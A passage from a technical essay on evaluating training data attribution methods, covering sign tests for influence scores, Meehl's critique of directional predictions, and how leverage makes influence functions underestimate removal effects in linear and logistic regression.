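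Neither procedure accounts for dependence between columns. If the training set contains 20 near-copies of a sentence, their scores will be right or wrong together for every query, so it makes sense to remove near-copies before choosing the pairs.

### Tests that every method passes

The self-influence of a training example is its influence on its own loss. Removing an example should make the model worse at it, and for a model trained to a true minimum, this is easy to prove. Let $S(\theta)$ be the total loss on all the other examples. Since $\theta^*$ minimizes the loss with $z$ included and $\theta^*_{-z}$ minimizes it without $z$,

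$$S(\theta^*)+L(z,\theta^*)\le S(\theta^*_{-z})+L(z,\theta^*_{-z}) \quad\text{and}\quad S(\theta^*_{-z})\le S(\theta^*).$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling $S$ gives $L(z,\theta^*)\le L(z,\theta^*_{-z})$. The removal effect is therefore never negative, so the expected sign is positive for every example.

This looks like an ideal sign test, with an expected sign that rests on a proof. But the score is never negative either. When the query is the training example itself, both gradients in the influence function are the same vector $g$, and the score is $g^\top M g$, where $M$ is whatever matrix the method uses in place of $H^{-1}$. If $M$ is positive semidefinite, it can be written as $R^\top R$ for some matrix $R$, and then

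$$g^\top M g = g^\top R^\top R\, g = \lVert Rg\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The identity matrix, K-FAC and an $R$ filled with random numbers all pass, just as the true curvature at a minimum does. In the chance formula, $p$ and $q$ are both 1, so the baseline is 100%. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) observe in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that, for convex models, the estimated and actual effects of removing a whole group on that group's own total loss are also never negative.

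Curvature still affects the size of self-influence. *DIPBox* (2026), a framework for tracking regenerated datasets, uses the fact that self-influence is at most $\lVert g\rVert^2/\mu$ if the curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction. Someone comparing two curvature approximations could therefore learn from the sizes of their self-influence scores, but not from the signs.

A calculation with the exact Hessian can fail this test even though the identity matrix passes, because a neural network that has not reached a minimum may have negative curvature in some directions. If the curvatures in two directions are 1 and −0.1 and the gradient is $(1,1)$, then $g^\top H^{-1}g = 1-10 = -9$. For the usual approximations, the test can catch only errors in the code, such as a reversed sign convention. Those are worth checking for, but one example is enough.

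Queries that nearly copy a training example have almost the same problem. If the query's gradient is $g+d$, the score must be positive whenever $\lVert Rd\rVert<\lVert Rg\rVert$. A test that uses light paraphrases of training sentences as queries may therefore be very hard to fail.

The sign of an average influence over the training set can be guaranteed, whichever positive semidefinite matrix $M$ the method uses. If we split the training examples into groups A and B, with gradient sums $G_A$ and $G_B$, then $G_B=-G_A$ at a minimum without regularization, because the training gradients sum to zero there. The total influence of A on itself is $G_A^\top M G_A$, which is never negative, and its total influence on B is $-G_A^\top M G_A$, which is never positive. So on average, each group helps itself and harms the other, or has no effect on either.

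This holds for any split, even a random one. In the toy model, the gradients are 2, 1 and −3 for the values 1, 2 and 6. If the 1 and the 6 form one group, the products of their gradients, including each with itself, add up to $4+9-12=+1$, even though the two harm each other. Their products with the gradient of the 2 add up to −1. So if someone finds that the cats in a training set help other cats on average and harm the dogs, a random division of the animals would have shown the same pattern. Held-out queries avoid this because their gradients are not part of the cancellation.

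### Stronger controls

Even on a test that a method can fail, almost any score that reflects the content of the examples should do better than chance. A stricter baseline is a score that uses the easily available information but lacks whatever the method is supposed to add.

An untrained model has learned nothing, but it may still do well because labels enter the gradients directly, through the error factor in the last-layer formula. An untrained classifier with $C$ classes gives each class a probability of about $1/C$, so the error factor is about $1-1/C$ for two examples with the same label and $-1/C$ for two with different labels. With ten classes, these are about 0.9 and −0.1. If the features all point in broadly the same direction, an untrained network will almost perfectly follow the rule that same-class examples help and other examples harm.

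*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) measured how much attribution can be done without training. It computed scores from randomly initialized networks, including one for telling cats from dogs, and tested whether the scores predicted the outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data and whether they found flipped labels. Influence functions, TracIn (which adds up gradient products over training) and TRAK (which uses compressed gradients) all did better than chance on both tests. Representer point selection was close to random.

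The paper also compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. TRAK predicted the fine-tuned model's behaviour better with gradients from the model before fine-tuning (a linear datamodeling score of 0.182) than with gradients from the fine-tuned model (0.161). A method could therefore comfortably beat a 50% baseline without using anything the model learned from the fine-tuning data.

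A common alternative is to check only whether the scores change when the model is randomized. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* ranked training examples with a trained and an untrained model and required a low correlation between the two rankings. Influence functions and four other gradient-based scores all passed, but depending on the model is clearly a weak requirement. On the simple task of ranking an example of the query's class first, the average results of those five ranged from 0.226 to 0.996, with influence functions at 0.372. The cosine similarity of the raw inputs got 0.669, though it can't pass the randomization check because it ignores the model.

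A sign test must also keep the signs when comparing scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the original randomization tests in feature attribution discarded the signs, which may have skewed the results for methods whose signs are meaningful. If randomizing a model flipped the sign of every score, a comparison of absolute values would show no change.

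Shuffling the training labels removes the true relationship between inputs and labels but leaves the inputs unchanged. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) applies this control to image explanations. It permutes the training labels, trains a network until it has memorized more than 95% of them, and compares its explanations with those from a normal network on the same test images. The network trained on permuted labels is no better than guessing on new images. When the same control is applied to training data attribution, the expected signs should still come from the original labels. If sign agreement hardly falls, the scores probably reflect similarity between inputs. High agreement with signs based on the permuted labels would be ambiguous, because a network that has memorized those labels does depend on them.

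The plain gradient product uses the trained model but omits the curvature, so it is the natural control for any method whose claimed advantage is a better curvature approximation.

Text similarity, such as the BM25 baseline of Sindlinger and colleagues, doesn't use the model, but it can still overlap considerably with influence scores. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 queries to OLMo2-1B, a small open language model. BM25 and influence functions with EK-FAC shared 11% of their top 100 documents, compared with the 0.1% that unrelated rankings would share. When influence was computed without the curvature, the overlap was about 1%. The paper ranked documents by the absolute size of their influence, so a shared document might be helpful or harmful.

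BM25 normally gives no negative scores, so it needs an adjustment before it can serve as a control for signs. Without one, its sign agreement would equal the share of expected signs that are positive, which might be 80%. One option is to subtract each query's median score, so that half of the documents get negative scores.

A fair comparison between a method and a control tests both on the same pairs and counts only those where exactly one is right. Suppose a method gets 75 of 100 signs right and the plain gradient product gets 70. If only one of them is right on 15 pairs, the method is right on 10 of those and the gradient product on 5. A sign test on the 15 gives a p-value of 0.15, even before accounting for pairs that share a query. Both may score far above chance while the data provide little evidence about which is better.

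### Zeros and small effects

A score of exactly zero has no sign, and software may mishandle it without anyone noticing. Code that tests whether a score is at least zero will count it as positive, which raises $q$, while code that compares signs directly will count it as wrong. Dropping zero scores, as the textbook sign test drops ties, would let a method improve its result by giving zeros on difficult pairs. Counting each zero as half right keeps the 50% baseline and removes that advantage. Reporting the number of zeros also helps.

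If the expected effect is zero, neither sign is correct and the pair doesn't belong in the test. Including such pairs pulls the agreement toward 50%. If half of the pairs have no expected effect and the method gets 90% of the rest right, overall agreement will be about 70%.

Small measured effects are harder to judge, because training noise can reverse their signs. Suppose the true effect is half as large as the standard deviation of the noise in a single measurement, and the noise is normally distributed. The measured sign will be right only 69% of the time, so even a perfect method would appear to get 31% of such pairs wrong. Averaging over five independent measurements would raise the 69% to 87%.

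One solution is a dead zone, a range around zero in which a measured effect counts as having no sign. Its width should be based on the noise, for example two standard errors across random seeds, and the researchers should fix it before they see the scores. The dead zone should apply to the measured effects, not the scores, so that every method is tested on the same pairs. Hu and colleagues used a threshold of exactly zero and left out no small effects afterward, which prevented them from choosing a convenient cut-off. But they say that a replication should check whether values close to zero keep their signs.

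## How much does a correct sign support a method?

Sign agreement well above the chance baseline shows that a method's scores contain some information about direction, but it is less clear how far it shows that the method is accurate. Psychologists have argued over a similar problem since the 1960s, because many of their theories predict only a sign, such as that one group will score higher than another or that two traits will rise together.

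### Meehl's argument

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, starts from the claim that almost no effect in psychology is exactly zero. He and David Lykken had data on 45 variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, for more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the possible pairs. If two groups almost always differ at least slightly, the only open question is which one scores higher.

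Meehl then imagines one urn containing every theory in some area of psychology and another containing every possible experiment. Someone draws one of each at random and pretends that the theory predicts a higher score for the experimental group. The theory has nothing to do with the experiment, but the prediction is right half the time. A correct prediction here is like a weather theory's correct prediction of rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

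A worthless theory succeeds less than half the time in a small study, because the real difference may be too small to reach statistical significance. Larger samples and better instruments make the difference easier to detect, so the theory's chance of success rises toward one half. Lykken (1968), in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research*, and Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, estimated the chance for realistic studies.

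| Typical strength of unrelated effects | Size of study | Chance that a worthless theory succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | Any | 5% at most |
| Correlation of 0.20 (Lykken) | 100 people | About 1 in 4 |
| Correlation of 0.30 (Meehl) | 74 people | About 1 in 3 |
| Anything but zero | Unlimited | 1 in 2 |

In physics, more precise data usually make a test harder to pass, because the theory predicts a number. This isn't so when a method predicts only the sign of a removal effect. Suppose the effect could lie anywhere between −0.05 and +0.05, with every value equally likely. A guess that it is positive will be right half the time, however precise the measurement. A guess of +0.02 will fit the data 20% of the time if the measurement is accurate to within 0.01, but only 2% of the time if it is accurate to within 0.001.

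Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, recommends predicting ranges, orderings or the shapes of curves when a theory can't predict a number. An ordering can be a demanding test. Random guesses get five signs right one time in 32, but put five effects in the right order only one time in 120.

Lykken gives an example of how little a correct direction can prove. A psychologist had proposed that some psychiatric patients unconsciously believe that babies are conceived through the mouth and born through the anus. If so, these patients should tend both to see frogs in inkblots and to have eating disorders. As predicted, 19 of 31 patients who saw frogs had eating disorders, compared with 5 of 31 who did not. Lykken asked 20 colleagues how probable the theory was, before and after telling them the result. The median answer was 1% both times. They found it easier to believe that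 something else, such as immaturity, explained both the frogs and the eating disorders.

### The replies

Lykken proposed testing many predictions of the same theory. If each has an even chance of succeeding by luck, ten independent predictions will all succeed about one time in a thousand. Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, defends this solution and points out that a typical study is complex enough to test several directional predictions at once. But as Lykken acknowledged, predictions from one theory often share assumptions and use the same sample, so they may not be independent.

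Serlin and Lapsley objected in *Rationality in Psychological Research* (1985) that Meehl's urns describe an imaginary case, because researchers deduce directions from theories instead of assigning them at random, and no real theory is completely without merit. They also proposed a "good-enough principle," under which a researcher should state in advance both the direction of an effect and how large it must be. A tiny effect in the right direction would then no longer count as a success, even in a very large study.

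The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in a January 2026 blog post (*OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, Statistical Modeling) that he had read Meehl's paper many times without noticing its main point. Physicists test the model they care about until it fails, as Copernicus's circular orbits did, and learn from the failure, while psychologists test a hypothesis of no effect that they already know to be false. Gelman doesn't think psychologists should imitate physicists, because precise models in psychology are too simple to fit reality. He thinks they should build the best models they can and keep gathering data until they can improve them.

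Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) defends directional tests by arguing that researchers often don't know the direction of an effect before they collect data, so finding out whether a treatment helps or harms is real progress. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Meehl's objection to inferring a theory from the direction of an effect. In attribution, too, a clearly positive removal effect is worth knowing about whether or not a method predicted it.

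### What carries over to attribution

The 50% baseline resembles Meehl's hypothesis of zero effect, because hardly any score that depends on the content of the examples will be completely unrelated to the true signs. Suppose a score has the expected sign for 52% of pairs in the long run, which is useless for most purposes. With 100 independent pairs, it has about a 10% chance of beating the baseline at the 5% significance level. With 10,000 pairs, it has a 99% chance, so the extra data make the test easier for a bad method to pass.

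Serlin and Lapsley's principle fixes this. If researchers require at least 80% agreement, or a stated margin over a control such as the plain gradient product, testing more pairs won't make the 52% score pass. Their other reply is less reassuring, because if real methods are never as bad as random guessing, then random guessing is not a serious alternative and beating it proves little.

Lykken's point about independence also applies, even when every pair has its own query. If all the expected signs come from the rule that same-class examples help and others harm, any score that reflects class will get most of them right, and adding more such pairs only repeats the same test. Adding tests with planted properties or flipped labels would make it harder for one shortcut to explain every success.

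The analogy fails in one important respect, because psychologists were testing theories, whereas a sign test may start from a secure theory and test the method. Algebra or retraining may already have established that an example helps with a query. The test is then more like checking a thermometer in melting ice, whose temperature is known. A thermometer stuck at zero would pass that check, so it also needs to be tested in boiling water. Similarly, a sign test needs both positive and negative expected signs.

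Meehl also exempted purely practical claims from his criticism, such as whether a feature of someone's inkblot responses predicts suicide risk. If a developer only wants to know which examples are harmful, and the test pairs are typical of the ones that matter, then high sign agreement is direct evidence that the method will identify those examples, and the reason it works hardly matters. Meehl's objection applies when someone also concludes that the method approximates the removal effect well, or that its treatment of curvature is right.

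### Nineteen out of twenty

A likelihood comparison shows which conclusions a pass supports. Suppose that a method has the expected sign for 19 of 20 independent pairs. It might be an accurate method that agrees 95% of the time in the long run, a crude similarity score that agrees 90% of the time, or noise that agrees 50% of the time. If the long-run rate is $r$, the probability of exactly 19 agreements is

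$$P(19\mid r)=20\,r^{19}(1-r).$$

The last two columns show how the result would change the beliefs of someone who started with probabilities of 50% for noise, 40% for a crude score and 10% for an accurate method.

| Explanation | Probability of 19 out of 20 | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate method (95%) | 0.377 | 10% | 26% |
| Crude similarity score (90%) | 0.270 | 40% | 74% |
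| Noise (50%) | 0.00002 | 50% | Under 0.01% |

The result favours the accurate method over noise by about 20,000 to 1, but over the crude score by only 1.4 to 1. Most of the increase in the first row comes from ruling out noise, and the crude score is still the most probable explanation. With one more wrong sign, the result would have favoured the crude score over the accurate method by 1.5 to 1.

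More pairs would give stronger evidence. If the method is accurate, about six pairs are typically enough to favour it over noise by 20 to 1, but it takes about 180 to favour it over the crude score by the same margin.

Choosing harder pairs is more efficient. Trafimow (2023), in *The power of directional predictions in psychology*, argues that the strength of a directional test depends partly on how obvious the prediction is and whether other explanations could account for it. For attribution, an obvious prediction is that a sentence very similar to the query will help. Harder pairs would include similar sentences that should harm and dissimilar ones that should help. If the crude score agreed on only 60% of these pairs and the accurate method still agreed on 95%, 19 agreements out of 20 would favour the accurate method by about 770 to 1.

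The 90% for the crude score is an assumption. The true figure depends on the pairs and could easily be higher. In the film-review experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the plain gradient product was almost always positive for correctly labelled reviews of the same class, so a test of such pairs could hardly distinguish that product from anything better.

### Passing and failing

Meehl's 1990 paper explains why a failed prediction doesn't by itself refute a theory. The prediction follows from the theory together with other assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nothing else interferes. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

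A sign test checks three main assumptions together: the method is accurate, the code implements it with the right sign convention, and the expected signs are correct for the quantity the method estimates. A clear failure means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

The third can fail even when the calculation is correct. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* shows that the similarity between two examples' features is, up to a constant, the exact effect of one artificial training step on a simple linear model. A similarity score could therefore measure the effect of that step correctly but still be wrong about the effect of removal.

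A failed sign test is stronger evidence against a method when the expected signs are more certain. Suppose a researcher is 70% confident in the method and its code and, independently, 80% confident in the expected signs, and a fault in either would make the test fail. After a failure, confidence in the method and code should fall to 32%. If the expected signs come from a proof and deserve 99% confidence, it should fall to 2%. When the expected signs are uncertain, a failure shouldn't greatly reduce confidence in a method that people already trust.

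The pattern of errors can help locate the fault. Agreement near the chance baseline suggests that either the scores or the expected signs contain no relevant information. Uninformative scores wouldn't consistently produce agreement far below the baseline, so if only one of 20 signs agrees and the baseline is 50%, the most likely explanation is a reversed sign convention.

Even a good approximation makes mistakes, so one wrong sign is not a clear failure. Meehl thought a theory with seven facts for it and three against was in bad shape, but Serlin and Lapsley reply that successful theories in physics survived many awkward facts until a better rival appeared. For an approximate method, it makes sense to set a threshold in advance. A method that gets the sign right 95% of the time in the long run will get 16 or fewer of 20 independent pairs right only 1.6% of the time, so it would be reasonable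 to count 16 or fewer as a failure.

We can't infer from correct signs that a method is correct. Every method that gives the same signs on the tested pairs passes equally well, including one that replaces every positive score with 1 and every negative score with −1. Agreement can also look excellent because two faults cancel out, as when the same person reverses the sign convention in both the code and the expected signs.

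Agreement can also be higher than it should be if a theory or method is right. Lykken estimated that the frog theory, on generous assumptions, predicted eating disorders in about 33% of the patients who saw frogs. The observed 61% was in the right direction but was so high that it was a problem for the theory. In attribution, even a method that always predicts the true sign should sometimes disagree with noisy measurements. If training noise leaves each measured sign with a 69% chance of being right, such a method will match 19 or more of 20 independent measurements only about 0.6% of the time. A method that matches that many may be matching the noise, perhaps because the researchers computed its scores from the same training runs that they used to measure the effects.

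## Why can every sign be right and the sizes wrong?

Multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. If a method multiplies each example's true effect by a different positive number, it will do as well on a sign test as the true effects would, however wrong its sizes are. Suppose three examples have removal effects of 5, 4 and −1, and a method multiplies them by 0.1, 1 and 20. Its scores are 0.5, 4 and −20. All three signs are right, but the method reverses the examples' order by magnitude and changes the total from +8 to −15.5.

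The positive scores still rank above the negative ones. Within each of those two groups, though, any order is possible.

Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately use such factors when they divide every training gradient by its length. The influence function also introduces one, but as an error, and in linear regression we can calculate its exact size.

### Leverage in linear regression

A linear regression predicts $x^\top\theta$ for an input with features $x$, and training minimizes the sum of squared errors. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. Each training point has a residual $e_i$, its target minus its fitted value, and a leverage

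$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i.$$

If we raise the target of point $i$ by 1 and refit, the fitted value at that point rises by its leverage, $h_i$. Leverage is between 0 and 1 and is high for points whose inputs are unlike the rest of the data.

Take the prediction at some input $x$ as the quantity of interest, instead of a loss. The influence function's estimate of how much it changes when we remove point $i$ is

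$$\hat\Delta_i = -\,x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i\, e_i.$$

As Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, point out, this is the effect of keeping the point but moving its target onto the current fit. Removing the point changes the model more than that. When the target moves by $-e_i$, the fitted line follows it by $-h_ie_i$, so the target is off the line again and has to move by another $-h_ie_i$. The line follows by $-h_i^2e_i$, and so on. The moves add up to

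$$-e_i\,(1+h_i+h_i^2+\dots) = -\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

At the end of this process the target lies exactly on the line. The point no longer pulls the line in either direction, so this must be the line that we would get without it. The exact removal effect is therefore

$$\Delta_i = \frac{\hat\Delta_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Statisticians have known this formula since the 1970s. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the influence function keeps only the first term of the series and that higher-order approximations keep more terms.

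Since $1-h_i$ is positive, the estimate always has the right sign, but it is too small by a factor that grows without limit as the leverage $h_i$ approaches 1. The true effect is twice the estimate at a leverage of 0.5, ten times at 0.9 and a thousand times at 0.999. If no feature is redundant, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so with 10 parameters and 10,000 examples the average leverage is 0.001 and most estimates are nearly exact. With half as many parameters as examples, the average is 0.5.

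The sign is right only because this factor is positive. Geertsema and Geertsema studied a different factor, the residual. For squared error, the effect of giving an example more weight equals the prediction's sensitivity to the example's target, multiplied by the residual. Because the residual can be negative, using influence scores to predict the effect of changing labels would get many directions wrong. On three datasets, the correlation between the predicted and actual shifts was between −0.08 and 0.03.

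### An example with two points

Fit the line $y = ax$ to the points (3, 7) and (1, −1). The best slope is

$$a = \frac{3\cdot 7 + 1\cdot(-1)}{3^2+1^2} = \frac{20}{10} = 2.$$

The residuals are $7-6=1$ and $-1-2=-3$, and the leverages are $9/10$ and $1/10$. At $x=1$ the model predicts 2. The influence estimate is $-(3/10)\cdot 1=-0.3$ for removing the first point and $-(1/10)\cdot(-3)=+0.3$ for removing the second.

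With only one point left, the line passes through it. Without (3, 7) the slope is −1, and without (1, −1) it is 7/3.

| Point removed | Leverage | Influence estimate | Actual change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 7) | 0.9 | −0.3 | −3 |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.33 |

Both signs are right, but the estimates make the two points look equally important, when removing the first has nine times the effect of removing the second. The training gradients cancel at the minimum, so with two points the estimates must be equal and opposite, though the true effects need not be.

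### When the measured quantity is curved

The removal effect is usually measured on a loss, and then even the sign of the estimate may be wrong. Suppose the true value at $x=1$ is 1 and the loss is the squared error there. The model predicts 2, so the loss is 1. Without the first point it predicts −1, so the loss is 4, an increase of 3. The influence function multiplies the slope of the loss, 2, by the estimated change in the prediction, −0.3, and gives −0.6. This marks the point as harmful, because it implies that removing the point would lower the loss, when removal actually raises it.

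Removing the point moves the prediction past the true value and leaves it farther away than it started. The loss falls and then rises, which a straight-line approximation can't represent. Correcting only for leverage makes the estimate worse, because it extends the same straight line ten times as far.

| Estimated change in loss | Without (3, 7) | Without (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.6 | +0.6 |
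| Corrected for leverage only | −6 | +0.67 |
| Corrected for the curved loss only | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| Corrected for both (exact here) | +3 | +0.78 |

*Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) proposes making both corrections. It enlarges the estimated change in the parameters by a factor of $1/(1-h_i)$, then computes the query's loss at the new parameters instead of using the slope of the loss at the old ones. This takes about as much computation as the ordinary influence function.

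The same two errors explain the results of the opening toy model, which fits a mean to 1, 2 and 6. Fitting a mean is a linear regression where each point has leverage 1/3, so the correction factor is 1.5. For the value 6, correcting for leverage raises the estimate from 2 to 3, and the curvature of the loss adds 1.125, giving the actual effect of 4.125. For the value 1, correcting for leverage lowers the estimate from −1.33 to −2, and curvature raises it to −1.5. The influence function looked more accurate for the harmful values only because its two errors partly cancelled.

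In linear regression, only negative scores can have the wrong sign for this reason. Squared error and most other common losses are convex, so they never fall below their tangents. The actual change in loss is therefore at least $1/(1-h_i)$ times the influence estimate. If the estimate is positive, the actual effect is positive and at least as large. If the estimate is negative, the actual effect could be negative, zero or positive. An example scored as helpful is therefore helpful, but one scored as harmful may not be harmful. This is a problem for data cleaning, which relies on the negative scores.

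The estimate of a training point's effect on its own loss can't have the wrong sign, but its size can be even further off. For squared error, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives an influence estimate of $2e_i^2h_i$, while the exact increase in loss is $e_i^2/(1-h_i)^2 - e_i^2$. In the two-point example, the estimate is 1.8 for both points, but the actual increases are 99 and 2.1.

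Koh and colleagues give limits for this error in models with a penalty on large parameters. They compare the influence function with a Newton step, a better approximation that recomputes the curvature without the removed examples and is exact for linear regression. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty, $\sigma$ the largest curvature of the total training loss in any direction, and $r=\sigma/\lambda$. Apart from terms that involve third derivatives, the Newton estimate of the effect on self-loss is at least as large as the influence estimate and at most

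$$1+\tfrac32 r+\tfrac12 r^2$$

times as large. With a strong penalty, $r=1$, the upper limit is 3. With $r=100$ it is 5,151, which hardly restricts the size at all. In their experiments $r$ was large, yet the points followed a tight curve, so the influence function was much better at ordering groups by self-loss than the theory guarantees.

### Picking the wrong example

Hu and colleagues prove that in linear regression, the example with the highest influence score may not be the most influential one. They consider data in which all but two points lie exactly on a line or plane, and one of the two has higher leverage than the other. The query is a weighted average of the two points' inputs. For any such dataset, some ratio between the two points' errors makes the influence function rank the wrong point first. This can happen because the influence function underestimates a point's effect more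 when its leverage is higher. For example, if the estimates are 0.9 and 0.5 and the leverages are 0.1 and 0.9, the true effects are 1 and 5.

Hu and colleagues chose the query to make the proof work. The theorem also holds for a range of other queries, but it doesn't show how often the top choice is wrong in practice. They conclude that scores can correlate well with the true effects overall and still be misleading for extreme points, which are often the points people are looking for.

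*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives a more dramatic example. They generated 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and added one outlier at $x=y=10^6$, such as a data-entry error might produce. The outlier changes the fitted slope from nearly −1 to nearly +1. But when they used influence scores to find the one point whose removal would do most to reverse the slope, they got an ordinary point instead of the outlier.

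An outlier this extreme pulls the line almost exactly onto itself, so its residual and influence estimate are both tiny. Here $1-h_i$ is about one billionth, so the estimate has the right sign but is about two billionths, when the true effect is about two.

### Adding up scores for groups

The influence function adds up the scores of a group of training examples to estimate how removing the group would change a prediction or test loss. Koh and colleagues tested these totals with logistic regression on five datasets, which covered hospital readmissions, spam, two image tasks, and links between chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group. They chose most of the groups non-randomly to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible. Many consisted of similar examples or of examples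 with large influence in the same direction.

The estimates were often far too small, but they tended to have the right sign and put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Groups with a negative influence on test loss were not underestimated, which is what we would expect from a convex loss.

Koh and colleagues also show that sign agreement isn't guaranteed. On artificial data, they found groups for which the influence function and the Newton step gave opposite signs. They measured a linear prediction, so the curvature of a loss can't explain the disagreement. They left open why the two estimates agree so much better on real data.

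Even exact effects for single examples don't add up to the effect of a group. Hu and colleagues describe two ways in which the sum can go wrong. One is amplification, which is easiest to see with duplicates. If the data contain $c$ copies of a point, each with leverage $h$, then removing all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.4, this is 6, not 2. If the influence estimate for each copy is 1, the estimate for the pair is 2, the sum of the two exact single effects is 3.3, and the actual effect of removing both is 10. While one copy remains, it does much of the work of the other.

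Effects can also cancel. Removing either of two examples may raise a prediction, while removing both raises it less than removing only the one with the larger effect. Someone trying to raise the prediction could therefore remove too many examples by choosing those with the highest individual effects.

Amplification can hide an entire cluster of outliers. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 points with a downward trend and ten outliers far to the right. The slope was 0.52 with all the data and −0.99 without the ten outliers. They then looked for up to ten points whose removal would turn the slope negative. When they selected points by influence score, they removed a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and the slope stayed positive. Selecting points by their exact single-point effects failed in the same way. They did find all ten outliers by repeatedly removing the point with the largest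 effect, refitting and recalculating the effects.

Hu and colleagues found that the step-by-step method also beat one-pass selection on a regression task, a classification task and a small neural network trained on handwritten digits. But the method requires refitting after every removal, which would take a lot of compute for a large model. It also can't undo an early mistake, so if the most influential single example doesn't belong to the most influential group, the method goes wrong at the first step.

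### Correcting the scale

If leverage causes the underestimation, the obvious remedy is to divide by $1-h_i$. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, do this for each example and then add up the results for a group. In logistic regression, the leverage includes the model's uncertainty about the example:

$$h_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability and $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss. In their experiments the correction took almost no extra time.

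They compared both methods with refitting after removing between 0.1% and 5% of the data in five classification tasks that used images, emails and sounds. The rescaled estimates were mostly close to the true effects, while ordinary influence functions typically underestimated them. The two methods agreed when there were many more examples than features or when a strong penalty kept the parameters small. They also added a mislabelled photograph of a car to the training set, and rescaling gave a much better estimate of how far this shifted the model's prediction for that photograph.

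This also helps answer the question Koh and colleagues left open. If most examples have similar leverage, the influence function shrinks all their effects by a similar factor, so their order barely changes. The estimated order should be wrong when leverage varies a lot, and Rubinstein and Hopkins found such a case when classifying cats and dogs. The relationship between estimated and actual effects depended on how they chose the groups, so a group with a higher estimate could have a smaller effect. The rescaled estimates remained accurate.

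Zou and colleagues trained logistic regressions on simulated data with twice as many features as examples, then measured how well the influence function preserved the order of the examples' effects. With a weak penalty, the average leverage works out at 0.69, so the influence function typically recovered only about a third of the true effect. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of examples, was still 0.88, so about 94% of the pairs were in the right order. With both corrections, tau was about 1.00. With a strong penalty, the average leverage was about 0.05, and the influence function ranked the examples perfectly with or without the corrections.

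They also prove that, for a broad class of models with many features, the influence function's estimate of the effect on test loss is close to $1-h_i$ times the true effect. The remaining error is much smaller than a typical effect, so most signs should be right even though the sizes are wrong. The overshooting in the two-point example is mainly a danger when one example can change a prediction a lot.

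*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) explains why having many features matters. With few features and a growing number of examples, the effect of removing one example approaches a value that depends only on that example. When the number of features is comparable to the number of examples, the effect also depends on all the other training examples.

Rescaling each example separately doesn't account for interactions within a group. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that large random groups need a second correction. If we remove $k$ of $n$ examples at random, the total curvature falls to about $(n-k)/n$ of its original value, so the parameters move about $n/(n-k)$ times as far as separate rescaling predicts. Removing a fifth of the data gives a factor of 1.25. The factor is the same for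 all groups of the same size, so omitting it changes the sizes of their predicted effects but not their order.

For logistic regression with normally distributed features, the same paper estimates that the plain influence function's typical error is roughly $\sqrt{d/k}$ times that of a Newton step, where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ is the number of removed examples, and $d$ is much larger than $k$. With 100 times as many features as removed examples, the error is about 10 times as large. The analysis requires $n$ to be much larger than both $d^2$ and $k^2$. It covers the size of the error in the parameters, not its direction, so it doesn't imply anything about how many signs are right.

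Rescaled influence functions have practical limits too. They still require inverting the Hessian, and Rubinstein and Hopkins report less accurate results on the sound dataset and on small samples of film reviews. They tested only logistic regression, in most cases on features from a fixed neural network. Networks trained end to end have no exact leverage formula, so retraining is the only way to measure the error in their attribution scores.

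### Which conclusions survive?

If the estimates are wrong only by a positive factor for each training example, we can still trust the direction of each example's effect. If the factor depends only on the training example, as it does for predictions in linear regression, we can also compare one example's effects on different queries. In the two-point example, the influence function underestimates the effect of removing (3, 7) by a factor of ten at every input, so its estimates correctly show that the effect is twice as large at $x=2$ as at $x=1$.

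Comparing different training examples is riskier. If their leverages are similar, a ranking will be nearly right, as it was for most of the groups that Koh and colleagues tested. Even when the overall rank correlation is high, the top of the list may be missing an outlier with high leverage. Group totals depend on the sizes of the scores, so even their signs can be wrong. Rescaling helps, but it can't correct for duplicates and other interactions.

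Payments are the most sensitive to these errors. If each point in the two-point example came from a different contributor, dividing the money by influence scores would give them equal shares, while dividing it by the sizes of the removal effects would split it nine to one. An error that multiplied everyone's score by the same factor would do less harm, because it would cancel out when dividing a fixed sum, though not under the royalty scheme that Zhang and colleagues analyse.

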